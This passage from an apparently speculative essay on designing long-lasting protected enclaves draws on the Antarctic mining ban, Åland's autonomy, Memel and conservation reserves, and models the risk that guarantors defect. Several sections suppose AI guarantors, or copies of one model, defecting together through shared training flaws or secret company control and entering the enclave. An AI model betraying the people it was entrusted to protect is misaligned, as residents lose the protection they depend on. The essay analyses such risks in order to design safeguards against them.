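Each of the 26 therefore keeps a veto, but other parties can get around it by leaving. If the conference adopts a change that has not taken effect after three years, any party can leave the protocol on two years' notice, a clause the United States insisted on during the negotiations. If 25 of the original states wanted to mine and one refused, its veto would block the new mining rules, but the other 25 could be free of the ban about five years after the vote.

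Nobody has yet had a strong reason to mine Antarctica. Ice covers more than 99% of the continent, and mining there would be extremely expensive. That may change. The Week's *Valuable minerals under Antarctica’s melting ice could mean a drilling-ban reversal* describes research forecasting that melting will make Antarctic minerals more economically viable over the coming centuries. The ban has also been in force for only 28 years, and even a ban with a 10% chance of failing each year would last that long about one time in twenty.

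The exception for science is already causing disputes. In May 2026, Russia told the treaty's members that one of its ships had carried out seismic surveys off Antarctica, and described the work as research. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) calls the surveys illegal prospecting for oil and gas, and reports that the ship's tracking signal had placed it in the Baltic region during the same season. The same seismic survey can serve either purpose, so the dispute is partly about Russia's intentions.

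Russia was among 29 states that reaffirmed the ban in 2023, according to Daily Maverick's *The Empire strikes ice* (2025). The chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee has accused Russia of violating the treaty, but allAfrica's *US Senate Chair* reports that Washington does not yet appear to have a strategy for responding.

The need for consensus makes it hard to remove protection and just as hard to add any, so a reserve can stay legally intact while a new danger destroys what it was meant to shelter. In May 2026 China, with Russia's support, blocked special protection for emperor penguins, which are losing the sea ice they breed on (The Straits Times, *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*, 2026). The separate commission that manages Antarctic marine life also works by consensus, and in 2026 it failed to create a new marine reserve for the tenth year running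 (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026).

### Autonomy in the Åland Islands

Åland is an archipelago in the Baltic Sea with about 30,000 inhabitants, most of whom speak Swedish. When Finland became independent from Russia in 1917, the islanders wanted to join Sweden. Finland offered them autonomy, which they rejected, and in 1920 it arrested two of their leaders. Under a League of Nations settlement in June 1921, Finland kept the islands but had to protect the islanders' language, landownership and self-government. Later that year, ten states agreed to keep the islands free of fortifications and, in peacetime, of troops.

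Åland's autonomy has many of the features that seem to help an enclave last. Only people with a regional form of citizenship can vote for Åland's parliament or buy land freely. Newcomers can normally apply for it after five years if they speak adequate Swedish. Finland's parliament can change the autonomy law only if Åland's parliament agrees by a two-thirds majority of votes. It must also follow the procedure for amending Finland's constitution, which usually means voting both before and after an election. Much of the islands' public budget comes from a fixed share of the Finnish state's revenue, a little under half a percent, so this funding grows when that revenue does.

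Åland's autonomy also outlasted its original guarantor, the League of Nations. The League dissolved in 1946 and the United Nations did not take over its role, yet new laws widened the islands' autonomy in 1951 and 1993. By then Åland had other protectors. Sweden was a friendly neighbour with an interest in the islands, and a party representing Finland's Swedish-speaking minority often sat in the Finnish government. Respecting the arrangement also places little burden on Finland.

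The islands' demilitarisation has been less secure. Finland put troops there during both of its wars with the Soviet Union between 1939 and 1944. It kept the islands demilitarised when it joined NATO in 2023, but some politicians and retired officers want to end that status because of the threat from Russia.

Åland's autonomy has lasted, but similar arrangements failed. In 1924 Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a convention that gave the port of Memel and its surroundings autonomy within Lithuania. In March 1939 Germany demanded the territory, where many people spoke German, and Lithuania gave it up. None of the four powers intervened. Having Sweden next door probably helped Åland more than the wording of its guarantees did.

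### Why more guarantors may not help

Suppose an enclave has three guarantors, and each independently has a 20% chance of defecting in a given century. If the enclave falls only when all three defect, the risk is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one defection is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance per century of a shock that turns all three against the enclave. When all must defect, the risk becomes 5% + 95% × 0.8%, or about 6%. The shock accounts for most of that, so recruiting more guarantors barely reduces it:

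| Chance that the enclave falls in a century | All must defect | A majority must defect | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three guarantors, no shock | 0.8% | 10% | 49% |
| Three guarantors, 5% shock | 6% | 15% | 51% |
| Nine guarantors, 5% shock | 5% | 7% | 87% |

For AI guarantors, the shock might be a flaw they all inherited from the same training methods, or secret control by one company. Three AIs from different developers, running on separate hardware, would therefore be safer than nine copies of one model.

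A charter that requires all guarantors to agree does not physically prevent one from acting alone. Mining in Antarctica, for example, cannot currently become legal without the consent of every state with a vote, but a single state could start drilling anyway unless others stopped it. The 0.8% figure therefore applies only if one loyal guarantor can hold off the other two. This is plausible if defence is much easier than attack. One guarantor might also be able to block the others if all three jointly controlled something an invader needed, such as machines that run only with all three keys, but this would fail once a defector could build its own machines.

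The enclave must also replace guarantors that defect. If it does so at the end of each century, and there are no shared shocks, the chance that all three defect within the same century is about 8% over a thousand years. If it never replaces them, each has an 89% chance of having defected by then, and the chance that all three have is 71%.

Even 0.8% a century is too high for the original target, because it gives the enclave only a 45% chance of lasting 10,000 years. With the 5% shock, the chance is about 0.3%.

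### What to put in the charter

The founders have the most influence while the future guarantors still need something from them, so the founders should first settle whatever a stronger guarantor would most want to change later. Matters that concern only the residents can wait, because the residents will know more about them than the founders did.

| Matter | Fix at the start | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
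| Boundary | The land, the sunlight, air and water it needs, and a limit on heat from outside industry | Additions and exchanges that the residents accept |
| Residents | Nobody may expel them or stop them leaving | Who may join them |
| Way of life | The residents decide it | Customs, work, schooling and technology |
| Income | A share of the outside economy | How to spend it |
| Guarantors | How many must consent to any entry, and how to replace a defector | Which particular AIs serve |
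| Cutbacks | Separate votes, the residents' consent and a long delay | How the residents organise their own vote |

The delay has to be measured in human time, since a fast-thinking guarantor could do a year's worth of thinking in a few hours. A delay of 25 years would give a generation of residents time to object, find allies or leave.

The charter should also make it easier to add protection than to remove it, which would avoid a deadlock like the one over emperor penguins. Additions would need a limit, or the enclave could gradually take over its neighbours' land. Another clause could stop a guarantor from citing damage it had allowed as a reason to shrink the enclave. Oman did this with its oryx reserve after poachers killed the animals.

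The exit clause is a harder problem. Antarctica's ban might have been stronger without one, but the United States might then not have signed. Founders may face the same choice with a guarantor that will not bind itself forever. They could accept an exit clause that requires long notice and obliges the guarantor to move the residents somewhere equally good first. Such a clause is worth having only if somebody can enforce it after the guarantor has left.

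A charter can't enforce itself. Either its guarantors would have to want to uphold its terms, perhaps because they include digital minds that keep the founders' values, or others who benefit from those terms would have to be strong enough to insist on them.

### When permanence is the problem

Permanent protection also makes mistakes permanent. The founders might draw the boundary in the wrong place, protect a cruel way of life, or exclude people who later generations would think obviously belonged.

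Conservation offers less extreme examples. In simulations by Kuempel and colleagues, shrinking some reserves in India and Nigeria raised the countries' scores for how well their reserves protected different habitats. IUCN wants governments to judge cutbacks case by case, because some restore land to indigenous peoples. Keles and colleagues note that when reserve rules were loosened in their data, about half the cases were for rural settlement or subsistence, and that such changes may strengthen a reserve by winning local support.

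One reply is to make the procedure for changing the enclave's rules permanent and leave most of the rules open to change. For instance, founders could let the enclave move only if the new site was ready and the residents had agreed before the old site lost protection. This would correct a badly drawn boundary, but it would not help people attached to a particular place.

A second reply is that ending a reserve by mistake is usually worse than keeping one by mistake. A government that keeps a forest by mistake can open it next year, but if it clears the forest by mistake, it may never get the species back. This argument is persuasive for forests and languages, but less so in the case of someone born into an oppressive enclave, who can't get the lost years back either. For that person, the right to leave matters more than the charter's good record elsewhere, and a child or an animal may be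 unable to use that right.

Any review that can correct mistakes could also wrongly close a good enclave. If the founders allow one review each century, there will be 100 reviews in 10,000 years. For the enclave to have a 90% chance of surviving them all, each review could have only about a 0.1% chance of wrongly closing it, even with no other dangers. With a review every year, the limit would be about 0.001%. Powerful outsiders would presumably learn to present their demands as corrections.

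Requiring the residents' consent would make that harder, but it would also let residents reject changes that outsiders had good reason to want, such as ending the mistreatment of a minority inside. The charter could permit outsiders to intervene in a few named abuses, such as slavery and torture, without giving them any claim to the land. Someone would still have to decide whether the abuse was real, and a guarantor that wanted an excuse to enter would be a poor judge.

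The founders could also aim for less than 10,000 years. A 90% chance of lasting 500 years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is about 24 times lower than the Amazonian estimate but much easier to achieve than the risk required for 10,000 years. Their descendants could then decide whether they still wanted the arrangement. If the protection lapses when they and the guarantor can't agree, they will have to negotiate again with a party that may no longer need anything from them. If it continues until the residents themselves vote to end it, they can correct the founders' mistake without having to bargain for their home.
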